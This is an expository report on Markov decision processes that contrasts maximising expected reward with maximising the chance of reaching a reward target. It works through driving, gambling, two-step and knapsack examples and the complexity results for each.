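# Maximising the chance of reaching a reward target versus maximising expected reward in Markov decision processes

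## Two ways to score a policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. At each step, the process is in one of several states, and a decision-maker takes an action. Chance then determines the next state, and the decision-maker receives a reward, which may also be random. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the decision-maker has observed so far. Operations researchers have worked with MDPs for decades. AI researchers later adopted them for planning and for reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error.

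The rewards of one run add up to the total reward, X. Two runs of the same policy can end with different totals, so a choice of policy settles only the distribution of X. Anyone who wants a best policy must first decide how to turn a distribution into a single score. The usual score is the mean, and the resulting problem is the expected-reward MDP:

maximise E[X] over all policies.

Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, studied a different score. They fix a target V in advance and look for the policy most likely to reach it:

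maximise P(X ≥ V) over all policies.

They call this second problem a probabilistic goal MDP.

### The drive to the airport

In Xu and Mannor's main example, a driver with a plane to catch chooses among routes. The time on each stretch of road is random, and the average travel time matters less than whether the driver makes the flight. The following numbers are invented to show how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose that no drive takes more than 100 minutes, and let X be 100 minus the travel time, so that a higher total is better.

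| | Motorway | Back roads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40 min (80%) or 90 min (20%) | 55 min, always |
| Average travel time | 50 min | 55 min |
| E[X] | 50 | 45 |
| Chance of arriving within 60 min (V = 40) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Chance of arriving within 45 min (V = 55) | 0.8 | 0 |

The motorway has the better mean. If the gate closes in 60 minutes, the back roads are still the better choice, because a driver who takes them never misses the flight. If it closes in 45 minutes, the motorway is better on both scores. Maximising the chance of reaching a target can therefore favour either the steady road or the gamble, depending on the target, so it is not the same as being cautious.

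Suppose the driver reaches a junction and can take either a road that always needs 28 minutes or a short cut that needs 20 minutes half the time and 40 minutes otherwise. A driver who minimises average time always takes the 28-minute road. One who wants to catch the plane also takes it with 30 minutes left, but with 25 minutes left takes the short cut, because it has an even chance of arriving in time and the 28-minute road has none. Under the second objective, the best action therefore depends on the reward collected so far as well as on the place, so the usual solution method adds the running total to the state.

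Transport researchers call this problem stochastic on-time arrival. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to it and lists related problems: a player needs a minimum score to enter the next stage of a game, and a message must cross a network before a deadline. The paper presents such policies as reliable and refers to guaranteed performance, which slightly overstates the case because the highest achievable probability of success may still be low. If the gate closes in 45 minutes, the driver's best chance of arriving on time is 0.8, and if it closes in 35 minutes, the chance is zero.

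### One formula for both

Decision theorists describe preferences over gambles with a utility function u, which assigns a value to each possible total. The decision-maker maximises E[u(X)]. Both objectives have this form. If u is the straight line u(x) = x, the score is the mean. If u is a step, equal to 1 when x ≥ V and 0 otherwise, the score is P(X ≥ V), because the average of a quantity that is always 1 or 0 is the chance that it is 1.

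*Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* (Koenig, Muise and Sanner, 2018) gives an interpretation of each shape of utility function. A linear utility describes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who is indifferent between a gamble and receiving its average payoff for certain. A step utility describes a deadline or a resource limit, as when a lunar rover has to reach a science target before its energy runs out. Koenig, Muise and Sanner also warn that one cannot in general replace the reward at each time step with its utility and add those up. The utility applies to the total reward, just as whether a trip is on time depends on its total duration.

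Nearly everyone maximises the mean, partly because it is convenient. With expected total reward, the best next action depends only on the current state, and efficient algorithms exploit this. The mean also suits repeated decisions, because over many repetitions a decision-maker ends up with the average. A courier who drives to the airport every day and pays for each minute should therefore take the motorway and save an average of five minutes a trip. Koenig and colleagues point out that many planning problems, such as responding to an oil spill or manoeuvring a spacecraft, have high stakes and arise only once, so no later attempts can even out a bad result.

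### The mean as a random target

The two objectives are closer relatives than the table suggests. Let X lie between 0 and M, and let U be a random target, independent of X, that is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. If the total turns out to be x, the chance that the target lies at or below it is x/M. Averaging over all values of X gives P(X ≥ U) = E[X]/M, or

E[X] = M · P(X ≥ U).

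A policy that maximises the mean is therefore also the policy most likely to beat a uniformly random target. In the airport case, suppose the driver does not know when the gate closes and thinks every moment of the next 100 minutes equally likely. The motorway takes 40 minutes with probability 0.8, and the gate is then still open with probability 0.6. It takes 90 minutes with probability 0.2, and the gate is then still open with probability 0.1. The overall chance of arriving before the gate closes is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. For the back roads it is 0.45. These are the two means from the table, divided by 100. The courier and the traveller can both be seen as maximising a probability of success, but with different knowledge of the target.

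Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, proved the general version. Any increasing, right-continuous utility function u on a bounded range of prizes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the cumulative distribution function of some random target T, so u(x) = P(T ≤ x). If T is independent of the gamble X, then E[u(X)] = P(X ≥ T). An agent who maximises the expected value of such a utility function therefore behaves as if maximising the probability of reaching an uncertain target. LiCalzi (1999), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, interprets the utility of 100 euros as the probability that the agent's target is at most 100 euros.

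A risk-averse person has a concave utility function, one that flattens as wealth grows. Castagnoli and Li Calzi interpret it as a pessimistic benchmark, in which low values are the most likely. A straight-line utility function corresponds to a benchmark about which the agent has almost no information, although an exponential curve can also meet their formal condition for that. A step function corresponds to a benchmark that the agent knows exactly.

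### The case for targets

Xu and Mannor cite Castagnoli and Li Calzi when they write that decision theory justifies the probabilistic goal. The theorem supports a somewhat weaker claim, that target-seeking in general is as rational as maximising expected utility because the two are equivalent. It does not single out a target known for certain. A fixed target violates one of the axioms in the paper's appendix, which requires preferences to be continuous, because sure prizes just below V all score 0 while V itself scores 1. This jump may be acceptable to a traveller whose plane leaves at a set time, since missing it by a second is as bad as missing it by an hour, but it is harder to justify for an investor who picks a round number as a goal.

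Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of the benchmark: the value of walking away from the choice, a threshold of ruin that the agent knows only roughly, or the prize that a person in the agent's position could fairly expect. They write that none seems "completely convincing to us", but they find all three more illuminating than the usual talk of measurable utility. The equivalence with expected utility also requires the benchmark to be independent of the gamble. Allowing the benchmark to depend on the gamble breaks the equivalence and gives a wider family of models.

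An older argument for targets starts from the limits of human calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon doubted that people can attach a value and a probability to every outcome. He proposed a payoff with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by an aspiration level. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but this payoff scores them the same. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, so the seller never has both prices to compare, and that a two-valued payoff may be a good enough approximation to the true utility when extra money quickly loses its value to the seller.

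Simon's main evidence was the saving in effort. In two chess positions, sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search for a clearly winning line needed fewer than 100 of them. This argument does not carry over to MDPs with known probabilities, where the target makes the computation harder. Xu and Mannor prove that the probabilistic goal problem is NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Simon's rule also looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, which amounts to P(X ≥ V) = 1, rather than maximising that probability, and it may find none. An earlier draft under the same title, Simon (1953), is closer to the subject of this report because its rule seems to allow a small probability of a payoff below the required level.

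Simon's aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, whereas V in a probabilistic goal MDP is fixed. The airline sets V for the traveller, but in many other problems nobody does. The answer may then depend on an arbitrary number, as it did when the deadline in the table changed from 60 to 45 minutes.

Instead of choosing the target V, the decision-maker can choose a probability, such as 95%, and look for the policy that meets the best target with that probability. In the driving example, 95% of drives take at most 90 minutes on the motorway and at most 55 on the back roads, so the driver would choose the back roads. The corresponding level of reward is a quantile, known in finance as value-at-risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) shows that fixing the probability and fixing the target are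 dual problems. One can find the best quantile by solving a series of fixed-target problems, each time minimising the probability of ending at or below the target, and raising the target until no policy improves on it.

### From one score to the other

A good mean implies something about the chance of success, provided that the total has a ceiling. Suppose X never exceeds M, the mean is m, and V lies below M. Write q for P(X ≥ V). Successful runs contribute at most M each and failed runs less than V each, so m ≤ qM + (1 − q)V, and rearranging gives

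P(X ≥ V) ≥ (m − V)/(M − V).

For the motorway, with m = 50, V = 40 and M = 100, the bound is 10/60, or about 0.17, while the true probability is 0.8. For the back roads, the bound is 5/60, or about 0.08, and the true probability is 1. The bound therefore ranks the motorway higher, although the back roads are more likely to reach the target. The bound guarantees a 95% chance only if the mean is at least 97, which corresponds to an average drive of three minutes. When the mean is no higher than the target, the bound gives no information.

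Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) nonetheless use the inequality in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*. They train programs on tasks written as trees of simpler requirements, such as "reach A before reaching B". Each run's score is positive only if the run satisfies the task, and is larger when it does so by a wider margin. They guarantee that the probability of satisfying the task is at least the mean score divided by the highest possible score, which is the bound above with V = 0. If the effects of actions are deterministic and a positive score is achievable from every starting state, a policy with the highest mean score satisfies the task with probability one.

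The bound is loose under uncertainty, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge, and a policy that maximises the mean score may not maximise the chance of satisfying the task. Suppose the highest possible score is 10, and one policy scores 10 in nine runs out of ten but fails with a score of 0 in the tenth. Its mean is 9. A second policy succeeds in every run with a score of 1, so its mean is 1. Training on the mean selects the first policy, although the second is more likely to satisfy the task.

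In the other direction one needs a floor. If X never falls below L and P(X ≥ V) = p, then successful runs contribute at least V and failed runs at least L, so

E[X] ≥ pV + (1 − p)L.

With p = 0.95, V = 40 and L = 0, the mean is at least 38, so the average drive is at most 62 minutes. A policy meets this bound exactly if it arrives at the last permitted minute in 95% of runs and takes the full 100 minutes in the rest. Similar policies arise in investment. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) describes a strategy that maximises the probability of beating a target as "essentially an all-or-nothing strategy". If such a strategy pays V or nothing, its mean is exactly pV.

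Without the floor, p implies nothing about the mean for any p below 1. If the car breaks down in the 5% of drives that fail, and the journey then takes 10,000 minutes (about a week), the average drive takes more than nine hours, but the chance of catching the plane is still 0.95. Longer breakdowns would raise the average without limit.

Computer scientists distinguish liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, such as reaching the airport, from safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as a crash on the way. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner had to treat safety properties separately in their reward because no later action can repair a violation. Their margin score stops changing once a run has violated a safety property, so they add a penalty for each further violation to give the program something to learn from.

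## A gambler who must reach 100

A betting game shows how the two objectives differ, because the gambler chooses how much to risk in each round. In *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) study a game that Sutton and Barto use as an early example in their reinforcement learning textbook. The gambler starts with 50 dollars and wants 100. In each round the gambler stakes a whole number of dollars, at least one and no more than either the capital in hand or the amount still needed to reach 100. With probability p the gambler wins an amount equal to the stake, and otherwise loses the stake. The game ends when the capital reaches 0 or 100.

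In MDP terms, the capital is the state and the stake is the action. The reward is 1 on reaching 100 and 0 at every other step, so the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching 100. The capital reflects all past wins and losses, so the gambler doesn't need to keep a separate running total.

### Unfavourable odds

Suppose p = 0.4. Write v(x) for the best achievable chance of reaching 100 from a capital of x. The rules fix v(0) = 0 and v(100) = 1. For every capital in between,

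v(x) = max over stakes s of [0.4 · v(x + s) + 0.6 · v(x − s)].

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The gambler can use it to reason backwards from the two states where the game ends.

Suppose the casino accepts only 25-dollar chips. A gambler with 50 who stakes everything reaches 100 with probability 0.4. A gambler with 25 must stake it all and reaches 50 with probability 0.4, so the chance of reaching 100 from there is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A gambler with 75 stakes 25, which reaches 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves 50, so the chance is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The only real decision is at 50, where the alternative is to stake 25. That gives 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the gambler should stake all 50.

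One-dollar chips do not improve on these figures, because of the casino's edge. Each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average. Every run ends at 0 or 100, so the average final capital is 100 times the goal probability P, and

100 · P = 50 − 0.2 × (average total staked).

Wang and colleagues point out that the gambler therefore wants to finish with as little total betting as possible. A single stake of 50 gives 100 · P = 40, so the gambler reaches 100 with probability P = 0.4. A gambler who stakes one dollar at a time bets about 250 dollars in total on average and reaches 100 with a probability of 1.6 in a billion.

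By contrast, a gambler who maximises expected wealth declines to play if allowed to walk away. Not playing leaves 50 dollars, while staking it all leaves 40 on average. Every other way of betting also loses money on average.

### When bold play is optimal

In gambling theory, "bold play" means always staking the whole capital or the amount still needed to reach the goal, whichever is smaller. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that it maximises the chance of eventually reaching the goal in an unfavourable game. Schweinsberg (2018), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, sets out the conditions. Bets pay even money, and the chance of winning is below one half and the same in every round. The gambler may stake any amount up to the current capital, and there is no deadline. The result also holds when the capital and stakes must be whole numbers, as they are here.

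Dubins and Savage extended the theorem to bets at other odds, as long as the game still favours the casino. It can fail if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's capital, even if that chance is always below one half. It can also fail if the casino limits the size of a bet. Schweinsberg shows why with an example, converted here to dollars. Suppose the table limit is 30 dollars and the gambler holds 49. Bold play stakes 30. If the gambler loses, 19 dollars remain, and three wins in a row turn them into 38, 68 and then 98. A gambler who stakes 29 and loses has 20 left, and three wins turn them into 40, 70 and then 100. If wins are rare enough, a fourth win is too unlikely to make up the difference, so the smaller first stake is better.

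Bold play is still optimal if the limit is the goal divided by a whole number of at least three, such as 25 or 20 dollars here. Schweinsberg proves that it is never optimal if the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal, whatever the odds against the gambler. He does not settle the question for most rational fractions. So the advice to bet everything depends on details of the rules as well as the odds.

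### Favourable odds

Now let p = 0.6. Each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average, so the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus:

100 · P = 50 + 0.2 × (average total staked).

The gambler now wants to bet as much money as possible in total before the game ends, and small stakes achieve this. A single stake of 50 wins with probability 0.6. To find the chance with one-dollar stakes, write h(x) for the probability of reaching 100 from x. The gambler moves up a dollar with probability 0.6 and down a dollar with probability 0.4, so h(x) = 0.6 · h(x + 1) + 0.4 · h(x − 1). Rearranging gives

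h(x + 1) − h(x) = (2/3) · [h(x) − h(x − 1)].

Each extra dollar adds two thirds as much to the probability as the dollar before it. The second fifty dollars therefore add (2/3)^50 times as much as the first fifty. Together they must add exactly 1, so

h(50) = 1/(1 + (2/3)^50).

The chance of failure is about 1.6 in a billion. This equals the chance of success at p = 0.4, because swapping wins and losses turns one game into the other.

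Schweinsberg credits Ross with proving that one-dollar stakes are optimal in this game whenever p is above one half. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) attributes both halves of the theory to Dubins and Savage and calls the small-stakes strategy "timid". If half-dollar stakes were allowed, the chance of failure would drop to about 2.5 in a billion billion. If there were no minimum stake, the gambler could reach 100 with probability one, for example by always staking a fifth of the capital, or the amount still needed if that is smaller.

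Timid play takes 250 rounds on average, and after ten rounds the gambler can hold at most 60 dollars. A gambler with a deadline therefore needs larger stakes, even when the odds are good. With only one or two rounds left, the best chance from 50 dollars is 0.6, which the gambler gets by staking everything. With three rounds left, the best first stake is 25 dollars, and the gambler then succeeds by winning two rounds out of three, with probability 0.648.

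Now suppose the gambler can continue past 100, plays exactly ten rounds, and maximises expected wealth. Each dollar staked still gains 20 cents on average, so the best policy is to stake the whole capital every round. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 a round and reaches 50 × 1.2^10, or about 310 dollars. The gambler finishes with 51,200 dollars if he wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, and with nothing otherwise.

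| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| To maximise the chance of reaching 100 | Stake everything: 40% success | Stake one dollar at a time: almost certain success |
| To maximise expected wealth | Do not play: keep 50 | Stake everything for ten rounds: mean 310, 99.4% ruin |

Whether each objective leads to cautious or reckless betting depends on the odds. A gambler trying to reach 100 bets everything when the odds are bad and very little when they are good, while a gambler maximising expected reward does the reverse.

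The ruinous policy in the bottom right of the table comes from a linear utility function, under which every dollar counts equally. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* compares this function with others for a bettor who divides a sum of money among the horses in a race. To maximise the expected return, the bettor puts all the money on one horse. A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead bets proportionally, giving each horse a share equal to its chance of winning. In the coin game at p = 0.6, that means betting 60% on one side and 40% on the other, which has the same effect as staking 20% of the capital on the likelier side. If the casino accepts fractions of a dollar, the mean after ten rounds is then about 74 dollars, far below the 310 for the ruinous policy. But even ten straight losses leave more than five dollars, so the gambler is never ruined.

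In *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, the gambler starts with such proportional stakes, betting a fixed fraction of the capital, and switches to bold play when close enough to the goal. In the paper's calculations, switching somewhat earlier shortened the average time to a win but slightly raised the risk of ruin. Switching too early reduced the chance of winning and made the game longer.

### When the two objectives agree

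The two gamblers in the table disagree only because the rules let the second one walk away or play on past 100. If every run had to end at 0 or 100, expected wealth would be 100 times the probability of reaching 100, so the two objectives would rank all policies in the same order. In terms of utility, a step function and a linear one differ only in scale when 0 and 100 are the only possible totals.

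At p = 0.4, a gambler who cannot leave the game and wants the highest average final capital also stakes all 50, which yields an average of 40, the most possible. At p = 0.6, the same gambler bets one dollar at a time. At p = 0.5, the stakes make no difference, because the average capital stays at 50 and so every policy that finishes the game reaches 100 half the time.

Because the two objectives agree here, a programmer who gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure can use ordinary methods for expected reward to find the policy with the highest goal probability. The objectives no longer agree when runs can end with intermediate totals that count towards the reward. If a gambler at p = 0.4 can stop with 99 dollars and keep them, stopping gives the higher expected reward, but playing on gives the higher chance of reaching 100. Under the goal-probability objective, ending with 99 dollars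 is as much a failure as ending with zero.

### Moving the target

The solution also changes with the target. Suppose the gambler at p = 0.4 has 50 dollars and needs only 75. Under bold play, the gambler stakes 25. A win reaches the goal, and a loss leaves 25, which the gambler stakes again to try to get back to 50. If y is the chance of success from 50, then y = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 × y, so y = 0.4/(1 − 0.24), or about 0.526.

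The same kind of calculation gives the best chance from 50 for other targets:

| Target | First stake under bold play | Chance of success | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 0.942 | 48.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.526 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.400 | 40.0 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.386 | 39.0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.160 | 32.0 |

At the same table odds, a gambler who wants one more dollar will probably get it, while one who wants to double the money probably will not. A high goal probability may therefore reflect a modest target more than a good policy, and comparing two goal probabilities makes sense only if the targets are the same. The mean also changes unevenly with the target. A gambler who aims for 75 ends up with slightly less on average than one who aims for 100, because the lower target involves more betting in total.

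### A jagged value function

The best chance of success is just as uneven when the target stays at 100 and the starting capital varies. At p = 0.4 it is 0.376 from 49 dollars, 0.400 from 50 and 0.403 from 51. The fiftieth dollar raises the chance by almost eight times as much as the fifty-first because it lets the gambler reach 100 with a single win, whereas a gambler who bets all 49 dollars and wins is still two dollars short. The fifty-first dollar adds little because the gambler doesn't need it for that bet.

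A gambler with 51 can stake 49 at once, as bold play requires, or keep 50 in reserve and try to build the other dollar up to 50 by bold play. If that fails, the gambler still has the 50 to bet. Both plans succeed with probability 0.403. Wang and colleagues state in a corollary that the bold stake is the only optimal one at such levels of capital, but this tie is a counterexample. The error does not affect their formula for the value function, which gives the success probability of bold play.

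The formula follows from two rules. Let s be the capital as a fraction of the target, and let v(s) now be the best chance from that fraction. At p = 0.4,

v(s) = 0.4 · v(2s) if s is at most 1/2,

v(s) = 0.4 + 0.6 · v(2s − 1) if s is at least 1/2.

In the lower half, the gambler stakes everything and must win to continue. In the upper half, the gambler either reaches the target at once or falls back to 2s − 1. The left half of the graph is therefore a copy of the whole graph, shrunk to half the width and 0.4 of the height. The right half is another copy, shrunk to half the width and 0.6 of the height and raised by 0.4. Each copy contains two smaller copies, and so on without end, which makes the curve a fractal.

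Wang and colleagues prove that the values in the whole-dollar game are exact points on this curve. The jagged pattern in the textbook's plot is therefore a real feature of the problem, not a numerical error. They also show that the curve is continuous and always rising, although its slope is zero almost everywhere. At fractions such as 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the slope is infinite on the left and zero on the right.

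These properties cause trouble for programs that approximate a value function because they cannot store a number for every state. A common method divides the range of states into bins and stores one value for each bin. Another trains a neural network, but neither this method nor binning can reproduce the curve exactly, because a network's slope has a finite limit and a bin has only one value. Wang and colleagues also warn about algorithms that use the slope of the value function to improve their actions, since a slope that is zero almost everywhere is hardly any use for this.

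An approximation can still be close, however. With N equal bins, where N is a power of two, the smallest possible average error at p = 0.4 is 0.24/N. For a straight line it is 0.25/N, so by this measure the fractal is no harder to approximate than a straight line. The whole-dollar game has only 99 states between the two ends, so a table can hold all their values. Wang and colleagues expect similar difficulties in many other problems, but their evidence is limited. They mention fractal patterns that another researcher observed in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

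Their warning about the Bellman equation is more serious. If the gambler may stake any fraction of a dollar, the equation has false solutions as well as the true one. For example, it holds if every capital strictly between 0 and 100 has a value of 1, which would mean success is certain from any of them. The gambler can always choose a stake too small to reach either end, so each state can take its value of 1 from the next without the game ever finishing. An algorithm that only checks whether its values are consistent with one another could return this solution. Whole-dollar stakes rule it out, because a gambler with one dollar must risk it. A discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less, also rules it out, but the objective then rewards speed as well as success.

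### The other 60% of runs

A gambler who has reached 99 dollars at p = 0.4 has a 96.4% chance of reaching 100 under bold play. The first stake is one dollar, and it doubles after each loss until six losses in a row leave only 36 dollars. In about 3.6% of runs, the gambler loses all 99 dollars. The average final wealth is 96.4 dollars, less than the gambler already had, but the probability of reaching the goal does not depend on how much a failed run loses.

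For the gambler who starts with 50, the best goal probability is 0.40, so four runs in ten end at 100. In the game as Sutton and Barto describe it, the other six end at zero. The goal probability would still be 0.40 if the casino gave every loser 49 dollars back.

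## A machine to be kept running within a budget

In the gambler's game, the state is the capital, so the gambler always knows how much more is needed to reach the target. In most MDPs, the state does not include this information. A factory manager with a fixed budget for replacing a machine can see the machine's condition, but has to check the accounts to know how much money is left. Xu and Mannor test their method for probabilistic goal MDPs on a machine of this kind, but introduce the central idea with a smaller example.

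### Four policies for a two-step game

The example has a start state, a middle state and an end state. The first step involves no choice and gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the middle state, the decision-maker chooses between two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0. Action b gives +1 or −2 with equal probability, an average of −0.5. The target is V = 0, so a run succeeds if its total reward is at least 0.

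A decision-maker who remembers the result of the first step has four policies to choose from:

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Goal probability | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | +1 (50%), −1 (50%) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 (50%) |
| Always b | +2, 0, −1, −3 (25% each) | −0.5 | 0.5 | −3 (25%) |
| b only after a loss | +1 (50%), 0 (25%), −3 (25%) | −0.25 | 0.75 | −3 (25%) |
| b only after a gain | +2 (25%), −1 (75%) | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1 (75%) |

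Always taking a gives the highest mean, but taking b only after a loss gives the highest probability of reaching the goal. After a gain, a keeps the total at +1, which is enough, while b would put it at risk. After a loss, a leaves the total at −1, so the run certainly fails, while b has an even chance of bringing it back to 0.

Gaining the extra successes lowers the mean by a quarter of a unit and makes a quarter of all runs end at −3, a result that never occurs if the decision-maker always takes a. As in the gambler's game, the goal probability does not depend on how badly the failed runs end.

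The middle state is the same after a gain as after a loss, so a decision-maker who sees only the state must treat the two cases alike, and succeeds half the time with either action. Choosing at random does not help. If the decision-maker takes b with probability q, the run succeeds with probability 1 − q/2 after a gain and q/2 after a loss, which average 0.5 for every q.

Xu and Mannor prove that randomising never raises the highest achievable goal probability. A problem with finitely many steps, states and rewards has finitely many deterministic policies. A decision-maker who randomises could toss all the coins before the start, and the results would determine which of these policies to follow. The goal probability of the randomised policy is therefore a weighted average over deterministic ones, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. (Randomising can help when the probability is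 a constraint and the decision-maker maximises the mean.) They also show that the decision-maker needs to know only the time, the state and the total so far to act optimally, because neither the later rewards nor the target depend on how that total came about.

### Adding the running total to the state

The algorithm replaces each state s with pairs (s, C), where C is the reward collected so far. A pair of this kind is an augmented state. The actions and their chances stay as they were, and a step that pays r and leads to s′ moves the process from (s, C) to (s′, C + r). The old rewards now serve only to update C. The new MDP has a single reward, which is 1 if the process ends with C ≥ V. Its expected total reward is the goal probability of the old problem, so the standard backward calculation applies. Write v_t(s, C) for the best chance of success at time t, and T for the number of steps.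 Then

v_T(s, C) = 1 if C ≥ V, and 0 otherwise,

v_t(s, C) = max over actions of the average of v_{t+1}(s′, C + r).

In the example, the final value is 1 for totals of 2, 1 and 0, and 0 for totals of −1 and −3. One step earlier, with a total of +1, action a has a value of 1 and b a value of 0.5. With a total of −1, a has a value of 0 and b a value of 0.5. The best action is therefore a after a gain and b after a loss, and the value at the start is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

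One can also store the amount still missing, V − C, as Xia and Pan do when searching for the best quantile. The entries for the first step then give the best chance for each target from a single computation.

### What remains of the contrast

Every probabilistic goal MDP with finitely many steps is an expected-reward MDP on a larger set of states, so every theorem about expected reward applies to it. In that sense, the two objectives no longer differ. The same construction works for any other utility function u, with a final reward of u(C) in place of 1 or 0. Someone who believes that every reasonable goal amounts to maximising expected reward can count maximising the goal probability as an example, if they can choose both the rewards and the states.

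The two objectives still differ for anyone who starts with a given model. The decision-maker maximises the payoffs of +1, −1 and −2 under one objective but uses them only to track the running total under the other, and the two objectives lead to different actions after a loss. The conversion also requires whoever carries out the policy to see the running total. A manager with no access to the accounts is like the decision-maker who has to choose between always a and always b. The conversion also enlarges the set of states, which can become too large to handle.

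Xia and Pan describe a case where the original states are enough. Their target applies to the reward from a single step after the process has run for a long time. One can then replace each step's reward with 1 if it exceeds the target and 0 if it does not, and maximise the long-run average. This method fails when the target applies to the total reward because, as Koenig and colleagues warn, one cannot in general score each step separately and add up the scores.

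### Large numbers and fractions

If all rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, the total after T steps lies between −TK and TK. With |S| original states, Xu and Mannor therefore need about 2TK|S| augmented states. For a machine with four conditions, 20 steps and a largest cost of 5, that is about 800. If some costs include cents, the manager has to count in cents, which raises K to 500 and the number of augmented states to about 80,000.

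Computer scientists measure the size of a problem by the length of its description. In binary, 5 has three digits and 500 has nine, so going from 5 to 500 makes the number three times as long but the table a hundred times as large. Each further digit doubles the size of the table. An algorithm is pseudo-polynomial if its running time is bounded by a polynomial in the values of the numbers. Such an algorithm is fast when the rewards are small whole numbers, but can be impractically slow when they have many digits.

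When the rewards are not whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round each one down to a multiple of a small amount δ and solve the rounded problem. Over T steps, rounding lowers the total by less than Tδ. Call this amount ε. A run whose true total is at least V + ε still has a rounded total of at least V, and a run whose rounded total reaches V has a true total that does too. If π* is the policy that solves the rounded problem, then for every policy π,

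P(X ≥ V under π*) ≥ P(X ≥ V + ε under π).

The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, so a finer grid costs more.

This guarantee compares the policy with others that have to reach a slightly higher target, so the policy may still be far from the best at reaching V itself. Suppose a run has three steps and the target is 1. A steady policy earns exactly one third at each step, and a gamble earns 2 in total with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Rounded down to hundredths, the steady policy earns 0.99, so in the rounded problem it always fails and the gamble looks better. Rounding to thousandths or millionths has the same effect. The manager can avoid this by lowering the target to V − ε before solving. The theorem then guarantees a policy that reaches V − ε at least as often as any policy reaches V.

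### A knapsack inside an MDP

Xu and Mannor's proof that the problem is NP-hard starts from the knapsack problem. A hiker has a set of items, each with a value and a weight, and asks whether some selection is worth at least V and weighs at most W. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. Xu and Mannor show how to turn any knapsack problem into a probabilistic goal MDP with the same answer.

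A hiker can carry a weight of 5 and needs a total value of 7 from three items with values 3, 4 and 5 and weights 2, 3 and 4. The MDP presents the items one at a time. Skipping an item earns nothing and leads to the next one. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the process survives only with probability 1/2^w, which is 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16 for the three items. Otherwise it enters a bad state, incurs a penalty larger than twice the items' total value, and ends, so only runs that survive can reach 7.

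The chances of survival multiply, so the weights add in the exponent. For example, taking the first two items gives a survival probability of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, or 1/2^5.

| Items taken | Value | Weight | Chance of reaching 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any single item | at most 5 | at most 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 5 | 1/32 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 6 | 1/64 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 7 | 1/128 |
| All three | 12 | 9 | 1/512 |

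The weight limit of 5 becomes a required probability of 1/2^5 = 1/32. A policy reaches the target with at least this probability exactly when the items it takes are worth at least 7 and weigh at most 5. Items 1 and 2 together meet these conditions, so a suitable selection and a suitable policy both exist. If the hiker could carry only 4, the required probability would be 1/16, and neither would exist.

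Memory doesn't help in this MDP, because a decision-maker who is still in the running at the third item has survived every earlier choice and so already knows the total. The problem is therefore NP-hard whether or not the decision-maker can see the running total, and whether or not they can randomise. Maximising the mean is easy here. Even the lightest item leads to the penalty three times out of four, a risk that outweighs its value, so the best policy is to skip every item.

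The proof has a gap if the probabilities must be written out in full. Knapsack problems are hard only when the weights are large. A weight of a million takes 20 binary digits to write, but the probability 1/2^1,000,000 takes a million. The MDP's description is then far longer than that of the knapsack problem it came from, so an algorithm that is fast for the MDP need not be fast for the knapsack problem. The proof works if the description may give such a probability by its exponent. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) prove that the problem is harder still, even with probabilities written as ordinary fractions.

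### Budgets with and without decisions

Haase and Kiefer study processes in which each step has a non-negative whole-number cost. They ask whether the total cost can satisfy a condition, such as staying within a budget, with at least a given probability. They distinguish MDPs from Markov chains, in which chance alone determines what happens. They also distinguish processes that can return to an earlier state from those that cannot.

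| | No loops | Loops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | PP-complete | In PSPACE, and at least as hard as PosSLP |
| MDP | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

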